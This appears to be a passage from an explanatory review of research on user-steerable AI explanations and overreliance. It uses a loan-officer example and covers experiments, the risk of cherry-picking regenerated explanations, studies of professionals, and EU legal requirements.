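With self-input, a loan officer might say that income, savings and debt matter most, and the software would then emphasize those features whenever the model used them. This could help the officer notice a recommendation based on something irrelevant, but it could also play down the reasons the officer most needs to question. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people who used a chat built around features they had named were no better at resisting wrong advice than people who used an ordinary guided chat.

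### Learning which words a person considers relevant

Lai and colleagues tested self-input with movie reviews. An AI model judged whether each review was positive or negative, and LIME picked out the ten words that influenced the judgment most. The interface highlighted words in blue if they counted toward a positive judgment and in red if they counted toward a negative one. Some highlighted words, such as "this" and "to", gave no clue about whether the reviewer liked the film.

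To filter out such words, the software first had to learn what each person considered relevant. Participants read ten reviews and gave one of two kinds of input. In the open-ended version, they wrote down the words they thought were important for judging each review. In the critique version, they saw the words the AI had highlighted and said whether they thought each one was important.

Ten reviews contain only a fraction of the words that appear in later ones, so the software used the answers to train a small second model. This model represented each word as a list of 100 numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. If someone marked "wonderful" as relevant, the model would therefore probably treat "marvelous" as relevant too. The software chose its examples of irrelevant words at random from those the person had not selected. In each new review, the second model predicted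 which highlighted words the person would consider relevant, and the interface grayed out the rest.

The AI's prediction and LIME's scores stayed the same throughout, so graying out words is closer to changing the display than to recomputing the explanation. The user's criteria still determine which reasons stand out.

In the first study, 118 people judged 20 reviews, and the AI had got half of them wrong. Compared with a control group that saw all the highlights, people who had given input found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better. They also found the work more mentally demanding, probably because giving input was an extra task. Neither accuracy nor overreliance changed significantly, although both were slightly worse in the open-ended group.

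Open-ended input gave the software little to learn from. People supplied 11 different words on average, compared with 52 in the critique version. They mostly supplied praise, such as "masterpiece" and "amazing", and none of their ten most common words was negative. The second model then excluded some useful words, including "best" and "like". In one positive review that the AI had misjudged, the second model left "this" and "to" highlighted as negative.

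These participants surely knew that "annoying" is a bad sign in a review, but they didn't think to write it down. A loan officer facing an empty text box could have the same problem. Critiquing a list of the AI's reasons is easier, but an officer who does only that has no chance to name something the AI overlooked.

*Editable XAI* (2026) provides further evidence that working on an explanation helps people understand it. In this study, 43 people understood an AI better when they could edit its explanations than when they could only read them. But understanding is not the same as reliance, as the first study by Lai and colleagues shows.

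### Using other people's criteria

In their second study, Lai and colleagues removed the input task. They took a majority vote among the people who had critiqued words in the first study, trained one filter on the results and used it for everyone. The 161 participants saw either the original 20 reviews or a random selection, again with the AI wrong on half. On the random reviews, the results were:

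| | All highlights | Highlights filtered by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.6% | 95.1% |

The last row can be calculated from the published rates of overall agreement, 69.0% and 63.3%, because the AI was right half the time. People with filtered highlights rejected more of the AI's mistakes and still accepted nearly all of its correct predictions. This is better than the usual pattern, in which explanations make people accept more of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

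The benefit would be smaller in normal use, because Lai and colleagues deliberately included more of the AI's mistakes. The model was right about 85% of the time on its full test set. If people behaved the same way at that rate, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%.

The filter seems to have worked by weakening the apparent support for wrong predictions. When the AI was wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. When the AI was right, the share barely changed, from 77.7% to 79.2%. Many of the words behind the AI's mistakes were irrelevant, so graying them out made the evidence for the correct answer easier to see.

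In the second study, people made better decisions without choosing anything themselves, which suggests that good selection matters more than personal control. They did not find the AI more useful or the task more demanding than the control group did, whereas participants who gave their own input reported both. Control may therefore have made people feel better about the AI, while well-chosen highlights improved their decisions. If so, a bank could ask a panel of experienced officers which features matter and use their answers for everyone.

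But the two studies don't settle the question, because Lai and colleagues never tested self-input on random reviews. The panel's filter also brought no significant improvement on the original 20 reviews. People's mistakes on those reviews were concentrated in two of them, so the choice of reviews could explain why self-input appeared not to help. A fair test would randomly assign people to use their own filter or the panel's on the same random reviews. Even then, the panel would have an advantage, because a majority vote cancels out individual slips.

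Movie reviews are also an easy subject for this method, because most fluent readers know which words express approval. Lai and colleagues say it is unclear whether the filter would help if the people giving input knew little about the task, and they suggest asking experts. But experts can all overlook the same thing. If a bank's officers all regarded an applicant's time in the job as a formality, the software would gray it out for everyone. An officer would then be less likely to notice that a refusal depended on a mistaken employment date.

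### Do people steer toward what they want to hear?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what people already believe, and to judge that evidence less critically. People with this bias could use their control over an explanation to make a recommendation look better or worse than it is. An explanation that matches their own way of thinking could also make a bad recommendation easier to accept.

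In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) tested the second possibility with 167 people. Each participant predicted one of three things: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want another date with a person they had met. Participants first made some decisions alone, which the software used to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. They then decided 50 more cases, each both before and after seeing the AI's prediction and an explanation.

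The software mixed the person's weights with the AI's:

weights shown = α × user's weights + (1 − α) × AI's weights

The explanation reflected only the AI's criteria at α = 0 and only the user's at α = 1. Each participant saw ten cases at each of five levels of α, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The AI's predictions never changed, and participants did not know that the software was adjusting the explanations.

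Suppose a loan model gives time in the job a weight of 0.6 and income a weight of 0.2, while an officer's past decisions imply weights of 0.1 and 0.7. At α = 0.75, the explanation would show 0.225 for time in the job and 0.575 for income. The officer would see income as the main reason for refusing the loan, although the model relied mostly on time in the job.

In the income and dating tasks, people agreed with the AI significantly more often when α was at least 0.75. In the dating task, agreement rose even at 0.25. In the reoffending task, agreement did not change significantly, but people became more satisfied with the AI and trusted it more. Yang and colleagues also report that alignment made individuals differ less in how susceptible they were.

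Some of the AI's predictions were right, so more agreement does not necessarily mean more overreliance. But repeating people's own criteria gives them no new evidence about whether a prediction is correct, so there is little reason to expect them to agree more only when it is. The stable decisions in the reoffending task are somewhat reassuring, but greater trust could still affect later decisions, and participants were not deciding real defendants' futures.

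Matching people's criteria raised agreement here, whereas Lai and colleagues' filter reduced overreliance. One likely reason for the difference is that the filter left the AI's reasons in place and drew attention away from the irrelevant ones, which made some wrong predictions look poorly supported. The adjusted explanations replaced some of the AI's reasons with the user's, so even a poorly supported prediction could appear to rest on sensible criteria. A loan interface that follows the officer's criteria should therefore show how the model used them, without overstating their influence.

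The experiment also differs from steering because the software inferred people's criteria and applied them secretly. Someone who had entered the criteria might realize why the explanation seemed so reasonable and discount it, or might trust it more because they helped to make it. When the researchers revealed the adjustment, 71.8% of participants in the reoffending task objected to it, and 95.2% said such adjustments needed to be disclosed. People were more accepting in the dating task but still wanted to be told.

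Explanations can persuade without matching anyone's criteria. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports that people labeling news articles with an AI's help became more confident even when the AI's label differed from the reference label. Explanations that pointed to explicit evidence of bias in the article were the most persuasive. Participants' political inclinations had little effect on their decisions, which counts against the idea that people simply accept explanations that suit their politics.

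### Sharing someone's values but not their conclusion

People don't always prefer to hear that they are right. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a work presentation. For each dilemma, three AI advisors each gave a recommendation and reasons, and participants chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision.

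For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, one advisor recommended going to the party because it would show care for the friend. A second also recommended going, but because it would strengthen the person's reputation. The third recommended staying home, on the grounds that caring for a friend over the long term means not overextending oneself.

| Advisor | Share of choices |
|---|---|
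| Favored decision, for the person's own reasons | 31% |
| Favored decision, for other reasons | 29% |
| Opposite decision, for the person's own reasons | 40% |

The most popular advisor shared the person's values but recommended the opposite decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome an alternative view when it relates to something they care about. A loan officer might likewise take an interface's objection more seriously if it addresses the officer's own concerns about the applicant.

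The preference was modest, since choosing at random would have given each advisor 33%. It weakened when participants picked advisors for new tasks without seeing the advisors' recommendations. The gap between the advisor that shared only their values and the one that also favored their decision shifted by 12.9 percentage points toward the second. People were also less willing to use any advisor when it had a larger role. They declined 12% of the time when they would only consult it and 38% when it would act for them.

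These results are more consistent with those of Yang and colleagues than they first appear. In both studies, people responded well to reasons based on their own criteria, even though the advice itself could be unwelcome. Such reasons are therefore as useful for promoting a bad recommendation as for presenting a sound objection. We can't tell from Park and colleagues' study which effect is stronger, because the choices were hypothetical and nobody had to accept or reject advice. Park and colleagues also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, and people don't always act on their general values.

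### When valid methods disagree

A user who wants a more agreeable explanation may be able to get one without distorting anything, by choosing a different explanation method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often established methods explain the same prediction differently, and what people do about it, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods to explain one prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

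The data scientists cared about which features came out on top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Suppose two methods give these top three reasons for a loan refusal:

| Rank | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income: −20 | Time in job: −18 |
| 2 | Time in job: −15 | Loan size: −9 |
| 3 | Debt: +5 | Income: +4 |

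Two of the three features appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. No feature has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 0. Only time in the job appears in both lists with the same sign, so sign agreement is 1/3. An officer who wants to blame the low income could cite the first method, and one who thinks the income was adequate could cite the second.

Krishna and colleagues found serious disagreements between explanation methods in practice. They trained a neural network to predict risk scores for US defendants and compared every pair of six explanation methods. In ten of the 15 pairs, the two methods ranked some defendants' features in broadly opposite orders. Disagreement tended to be worse for a credit model with 20 features than for the defendant model with seven, possibly because more features allow more rankings. One data scientist recalled two explanations of a loan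 denial. A bankruptcy counted toward the denial in one and against it in the other, and the data scientist considered the prediction trustworthy only with the first explanation.

To see how people choose between conflicting explanations, the researchers showed pairs of them to 25 people from universities and companies, most of whom had used explanation methods before. About a third of the reasons participants gave for their choices concerned the theory behind a method or its publication date. In another 32%, participants said one explanation fitted their intuition better. For example, one person thought the number of prior offenses and the length of a jail stay should be important.

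Intuition was a reasonable guide in that task because Krishna and colleagues had told participants to assume that the prediction was correct. It is much less reliable when someone has to decide whether to accept the prediction. If an officer always picks the explanation with the most sensible reasons, a model that makes senseless decisions will look sensible, because the officer will be discarding the explanations most likely to expose a mistake.

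Users could try to resolve disagreements between explanations by choosing the most faithful one, but researchers measure faithfulness in several ways. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares such measures on tabular data and finds that they also disagree, which leaves users unsure how to pick a method. Of the 14 participants who told Krishna and colleagues how they handled disagreements between explanations at work, only two used a faithfulness measure, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, and five had no way to resolve them.

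Some disagreements don't need resolving, because the explanations use different comparison groups and so answer different questions. An officer who chooses the comparison beforehand, for a reason relevant to the decision, is using the control well. Problems arise when the officer tries several comparisons and keeps whichever result supports a decision already made.

### The risk of repeated regeneration

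Trying more settings makes it more likely that one of them will give the user a welcome answer. If each attempt has a probability p of supporting the user's view and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts will support it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the officer wants to approve an applicant, and each new explanation has a 20% chance of making the refusal look unjustified. If the officer generates five explanations, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With ten explanations, the chance is about 89%.

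The 20% figure is only an illustration, and real attempts are unlikely to be independent. Extra attempts are less productive when explanations of the same prediction resemble each other, as they often do, but more productive when users learn which settings help their case.

Regeneration also makes a supportive explanation weaker evidence that the officer is right. Suppose supportive explanations appear 60% of the time when the officer's view is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. A supportive explanation from a single attempt is then three times as likely when the officer's view is right as when it is wrong.

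Now suppose the officer makes five attempts and shows a colleague a supportive one without mentioning the others. The chance of getting at least one supportive attempt is 99% if the officer is right and 67% if the officer is wrong. The colleague learns very little, because a supportive attempt to show is only about 1.5 times as likely if the officer is right. If the colleague knew that exactly one of the five attempts was supportive, that would be evidence that the officer is wrong, because it would happen 8% of the time if the officer were right and 41% of the time if the officer were wrong.

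The officer can be misled in the same way without intending to deceive anyone. An officer who finds the first four explanations unhelpful and thinks the fifth finally gets to the point may remember only the fifth.

### Keeping a record and keeping other reasons visible

A log of each session, like the one *X-SYS* calls for, could prevent some of this. The interface could also show a count beside the explanation, such as "1 of 5 settings supported approval". This would help the officer and anyone reviewing the decision. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend that designers disclose adjustments to explanations and give people ways to verify them, although they did not test a log.

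A simple count of settings could also mislead, since five nearly identical settings give little more information than one. Officers might also explore less if they expected a manager to question every attempt. Asking officers to note what each new setting is meant to test would make the log more informative and might discourage aimless searching, though it would add some work.

Another remedy is to keep showing features that don't match the user's criteria. Lai and colleagues chose to gray words out because hiding them would have removed information about how the model worked. They suggest other options, such as underlining the mismatched features with a wavy line, or leaving the original explanation intact and highlighting the features that match. For a loan refusal, the software could gray out time in the job but still show that it lowered the applicant's score by 15 points. An officer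 might then ask why a supposedly minor detail had such a large effect. Lai and colleagues did not compare these designs, so it is uncertain how often people look at grayed-out features.

### Showing evidence for every answer

A more ambitious remedy is Miller's evaluative AI, which replaces the recommendation with evidence for and against each possible answer, including those the user doesn't favor. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that calculates the "weight of evidence" each feature provides for a hypothesis h:

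weight of evidence = log [P(feature | h) ÷ P(feature | not h)]

The fraction compares how common a feature's value is when the hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false. Suppose 30% of borrowers who default had been in their job for less than a year, compared with 15% of those who repay. The fraction is then 2, and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. A positive logarithm is evidence for default, a negative one is evidence against it, and zero is neither. If the features are independent, the software can add up their weights to get the total evidence.

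The method lets users apply their own criteria by giving each feature's evidence more or less importance. Le and colleagues give the example of a doctor examining a skin image in which dense hair carries a high weight of evidence. The doctor knows hair is irrelevant and can in effect multiply its weight by zero. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a web tool that similarly shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

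To test the approach, Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about six of the houses. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence but not which price it supported. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no recommendation.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence for one unnamed answer | Evidence for all answers |
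|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error in stated likelihoods (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Hiding the recommendation seems to account for most of the drop in overreliance, since the drop was about as large in both groups that didn't see one. Showing evidence for every answer mainly kept people from missing the AI's correct answers. People in that group also gave the most accurate likelihoods, meaning they were more confident when right and more doubtful when wrong. They took no longer than the others, even though Sporsem and colleagues expect this kind of support to take more mental effort.

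Compared with showing a recommendation, showing all the evidence reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points but increased disagreement with right ones by 6.6. Whether a bank should accept that trade depends partly on how often its AI is right. If those effects stayed the same, then once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time, showing all the evidence would lead people to reject more right answers than it stopped them from accepting wrong ones. It could still be worthwhile above that level if accepting a wrong answer cost the bank more than rejecting a right one. However, people who avoided the AI's wrong answer did not necessarily pick the right one, because they had three prices to choose from.

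Decisions about loans may also benefit less than decisions about house prices. If the only hypotheses are that the applicant will repay or default, evidence for one is evidence against the other. A weight of 0.69 for default is a weight of −0.69 for repayment, so a second list would contain the same numbers with their signs reversed. Extra hypotheses, such as "would repay a smaller loan", would give the officer more to compare. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better when an organization makes decisions at scale, as a bank does with routine loans.

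Like Lai and colleagues' second study, the experiment is a limited test of control because participants saw the evidence for every price automatically and did not choose which hypotheses to examine. If an officer could open only the evidence for repayment, confirmation bias might return. Showing both sides by default would be safer, even if it gives the officer slightly less control.

Balanced evidence can also be wrong. In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 people to explain their answers in writing. For one house, all the evidence favored a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. Everyone in the group shown all the evidence chose medium, but the actual price was high. Similarly, a mistaken employment date in an applicant's file would count as evidence for default and against repayment, and neither side would reveal the mistake.

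## Do the findings hold for professionals in high-stakes work?

Most experiments on explanations test students or online participants, who lose at most a small bonus for a wrong answer. Loan officers and doctors know more about the decisions they make, but they often have less time for each one and may have to defend it later. Their mistakes mainly affect other people, and a wrong approval and a wrong refusal seldom do equal harm.

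### Does expertise protect people from wrong advice?

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran two experiments on diagnosing skin conditions from photographs. In one, 623 members of the public judged whether moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In the other, 153 primary care physicians listed their top three diagnoses for each of 12 cases. All participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The researchers assigned the type of explanation, so participants had no control over it.

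The AI was right about ten of the 12 moles that each member of the public saw. Its help changed their accuracy as follows:

| Help shown | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

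Written explanations made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, as in many online studies. Overall accuracy still rose most with written explanations because the AI made few mistakes. If it had been right less than about 58% of the time, people would have done better seeing only its prediction.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes people stopped making. The AI's help improved accuracy by about 11 points on harmless moles and six points overall. Half of the moles were melanomas, so accuracy on those must have improved by only about one point. A missed cancer is much more serious than an unnecessary appointment, so the six-point gain overstates how valuable the help was.

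Wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, so Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's mistakes. But the physicians had little accuracy to lose, since their first choice without AI was right only 11.5% of the time. About half of them decided before seeing the AI's answer, and this half faced roughly 190 wrong predictions. At 11.5%, they would have started with the right diagnosis in only about 22 of those cases, so they had few chances to abandon a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

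The physicians also made limited use of good advice. With the AI's help, their first choice was right about 33% of the time, compared with about 79% for the AI alone. The right diagnosis was among their three choices about 60% of the time, so they may often have listed the AI's answer below their own. This looks more like general caution than an ability to tell good advice from bad.

A comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and relied on the AI more, is better evidence that expertise helps. But Xu and colleagues count people as "deferential" if they got wrong every case that the AI got wrong, which would include anyone who would have missed those cases without the AI. Given this definition, it is also unsurprising that deferential people were less accurate to begin with.

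*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports that physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. In the preprint, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, among physicians given written explanations. Each combination of explanation and order had only about 19 physicians, so the increase amounts to three or four people. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

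Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, their improvement was 8.1 points larger with the prediction alone than with written explanations, but the difference was not significant. But physicians who saw written explanations were better at knowing when they were right, with a correlation of 0.49 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.08 without AI.

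Other clinicians have been less resistant to bad advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations reduced accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help clinicians recognize the bias, though the biased predictions alone may have caused the drop. Xu and colleagues' physicians were 11.5% accurate without AI, so a drop of that size would have removed most of their accuracy. This is another reason not to treat their result as proof that physicians are unaffected by bad advice.

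*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) treats clinicians' deference as dependent on the person and the task. This seems more accurate than saying that experts are safe from over-reliance. An experienced loan officer may spot an implausible income immediately but be no better than a beginner at noticing that an employer entered the wrong start date.

### Letting pathologists decide what counts as similar

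In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave professionals a kind of control close to steering. Their tool, SMILY, helps pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, find similar images from earlier patients. These images come with diagnoses, so pathologists can use them as evidence. But the software may match images on a large, irrelevant patch of tissue when the pathologist cares about one small gland.

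Pathologists could correct the search by cropping the image, picking good examples from the results, or moving sliders for medical concepts such as "fused glands". SMILY represents each image as a list of 128 numbers. From labeled examples, it learns which direction those numbers move in when a concept becomes more prominent. A slider then changes the search:

new search point = original image's numbers + slider setting × concept's direction

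SMILY retrieves the images closest to the new point and leaves the neural network unchanged. To check that the sliders worked, Cai and colleagues had pathologists rate the results without knowing which came from a slider. The pathologists rated the presence of the chosen concept at 5.4 out of 7 with the slider and 2.6 without it.

In the main study, 12 pathologists each assessed six prostate images, using SMILY for three and an ordinary similar-image search for the other three. The pathologists had an average of about ten years' experience after residency. Cai and colleagues chose images that had previously received conflicting diagnoses.

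| Average rating (of 7) | Ordinary search | SMILY |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Trust in the system's capability | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Willingness to use it in practice | 2.67 | 5.58 |

All 12 participants preferred SMILY, but it had no significant effect on their accuracy or confidence. With only 36 diagnoses for each version, the study could have missed a worthwhile improvement or a harmful decline. Cai and colleagues say that detecting subtle differences would require a full clinical trial. Such a trial could randomly give some doctors control over the evidence and others a fixed selection, then compare their diagnoses of real patients.

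The lower effort with SMILY contrasts with Kölmel and colleagues' experiment, in which students found sliders frustrating. One likely reason is that SMILY's sliders used concepts pathologists already knew, while the features in the student experiment had no meaning. Similarly, a loan officer might find a control labeled "compare with other self-employed applicants" easier to use than one labeled "reference distribution".

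Some pathologists used the fused-glands slider to judge where a borderline case fell between two grades of cancer. The same slider could let a pathologist keep searching until the images supported a grade they already favored. SMILY never recommended a diagnosis, so the study can't show whether control helps people reject a wrong one. Trust increased without a detectable increase in accuracy, which is a reason to test this before treating professionals' enthusiasm for the controls as evidence of better decisions.

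### Testing an explanation or changing the model

A professional could also check an explanation by intervening in the model. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers as they investigated an image classifier's mistakes. In one task, the classifier went by a word written on the picture instead of the object shown. The software, SemanticLens, listed the model's internal features and scored how much each had contributed to the answer. One feature, for example, responded to text. Participants could then change a feature's strength and run the classifier again:

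new strength = original strength × (1 + m)

Setting m to −1 switches the feature off, and setting it to 1 doubles its strength. If switching off the text feature corrects the answer, the text probably caused the mistake.

All eight participants ran at least one such test and corrected the mistakes in both tasks. Before they could change the features, two expressed strong trust in the explanations because they seemed plausible. Once they could, six based their trust on how the model had responded. That is a better basis for trust, but we can't tell whether the controls caused this shift. Everyone used the explanations without controls first, so practice with the software could also have contributed.

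The participants also knew the right answer for every image, so they could tell when a change had worked. A loan officer testing a refusal would not know whether the applicant would repay, and could mistake the answer they wanted for the right one. One participant corrected the written-word mistake on the fourth attempt without identifying its cause. These tests also temporarily change the model's computation, so they go beyond explanation steering.

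Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, gave 74 healthcare workers control over the training data of a model that predicts diabetes. The participants were registered or in training, and 60 of them were in their twenties. They had ten minutes to improve the model. Half could choose which variables to include and set the range of values to keep. The other half reviewed automatic corrections and selected which ones to apply.

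People with manual control produced significantly more accurate models than people using automatic corrections, and a larger share of them improved on the original model (84% compared with 67%). Changes in trust and understanding did not differ significantly between the groups.

Participants in this study controlled the model, not an explanation. They never had to accept or reject advice about a patient, so the study does not measure reliance. It does suggest that frontline workers may know things that could improve a model. For example, if a bank's officers discover that employment dates are often wrong, correcting the data would help more applicants than leaving the dates out of explanations.

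Direct control also carries risks. One participant warned that "incorrect changes can be too risky". Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend having a group approve changes and making them easy to reverse.

### Time, accountability and repeated use

If people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, a deadline should make them check less. They would cut back most on controls that take a long time to use. In Cai and colleagues' study, updating a search by picking examples took a median of 86 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for the concept sliders. Three updates would take over four minutes with examples and 45 seconds with sliders. The pathologists had about 15 minutes per image, but a busy loan officer might not have five minutes for a whole file.

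Support that demands more effort from users doesn't always improve their decisions. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) tested six kinds of support with 108 people making decisions about meals for diabetes. Showing the AI's confidence significantly improved accuracy, but having the AI ask reflective questions did not. With only 18 participants for each kind of support, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the questions.

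An explanation can also distract professionals from what they are supposed to judge. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tracked the eye movements of 12 ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses. The AI suggested six changes to a shift plan. Each participant saw one version with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and one without.

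| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of viewing time spent on the advice | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Median share spent on the shift plan | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Average suggestions accepted (of 6) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Average confidence (of 7) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. Checking less would save time if the suggestions were good. But a suggested change could reduce overstaffing and still leave a shift without someone who has a needed skill, which the manager would notice only by looking at the plan. The study did not compare responses to good and bad suggestions, so it can't show whether checking less did any harm. The differences in acceptance and confidence were not significant.

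The same participants had trouble with information about uncertainty. They were almost perfect at identifying the days when staffing needed to change, but often failed to find the days when the forecasts were most or least certain. Their confidence fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7 when the forecast included a band showing its uncertainty. Experience in planning shifts evidently doesn't teach people to read such bands. A loan officer could have similar trouble with an interval showing how much income's contribution might vary.

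Accountability should make correct decisions worth more to people, and in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments, higher pay for correct answers reduced overreliance. But the effect of accountability at work probably depends on which decisions people have to justify. If a bank asks officers to defend every override but never asks why they followed the AI, an officer with doubts may find it safer to agree. The officer could also use the controls to find an explanation that will satisfy a manager. Reviewing a random sample of all decisions, including those that followed the AI, would give officers less reason to agree to avoid scrutiny.

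The effects of deadlines and accountability described here are predictions. Cai, Xu, Rollwagen and their colleagues did not vary either factor, and their participants did not make decisions about real patients or staff. Their experiments were also too short to show what happens after months of use. People might learn which recommendations to doubt, or they might stop opening the controls once the novelty wears off. A bank could test this by recording whether officers keep using the controls and whether they use them more on files where the AI later proves wrong.

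### What does European law require?

EU law gives people rights to information about some automated decisions, but no general right to choose how software generates an explanation. The main provisions are in the AI Act and the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

| Provision | Whom it protects or supports | What it provides | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | The applicant | Meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions | Since May 2018 |
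| GDPR Article 22 | The applicant | Limits on significant decisions made solely by automated means | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act Article 14 | The person overseeing the AI | A high-risk system designed so that people can interpret and override its output | December 2027 for credit scoring |
| AI Act Article 86 | The applicant | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Less clear, as explained below |

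Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in some cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract. The applicant can then give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. Article 22 can still apply when a person makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Overreliance by loan officers could therefore have legal as well as practical consequences.

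In February 2025, the Court explained what Article 15 requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company might meet the requirement by telling the customer how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

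That last suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation or the answer from a what-if tool. But the Court did not say the customer could choose which data to vary, exclude features or pick a comparison group. If a company says an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. Unlimited what-if questions can eventually reveal the model, so a right to ask them would make such disputes more likely.

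Article 14 of the AI Act is closer to the loan officer's needs. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output and decide not to follow it. Adjustable explanations could help a company meet these requirements, but the article doesn't require them. A fixed explanation could also comply if it supported effective oversight.

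The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that it postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices.

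It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk requirements, and the Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules for those systems don't apply until December 2027. The timeline has no separate milestone for Article 86. Until the date is settled, an applicant may have a stronger claim under the GDPR, if the refusal counts as an automated decision.

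None of these provisions prevents a bank from offering steerable explanations, but the Court's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" limits how the bank can use them. A steered counterfactual can leave out a main reason for the refusal, so the bank should also tell the applicant how it reached the original decision, whatever settings the officer or applicant later chooses.
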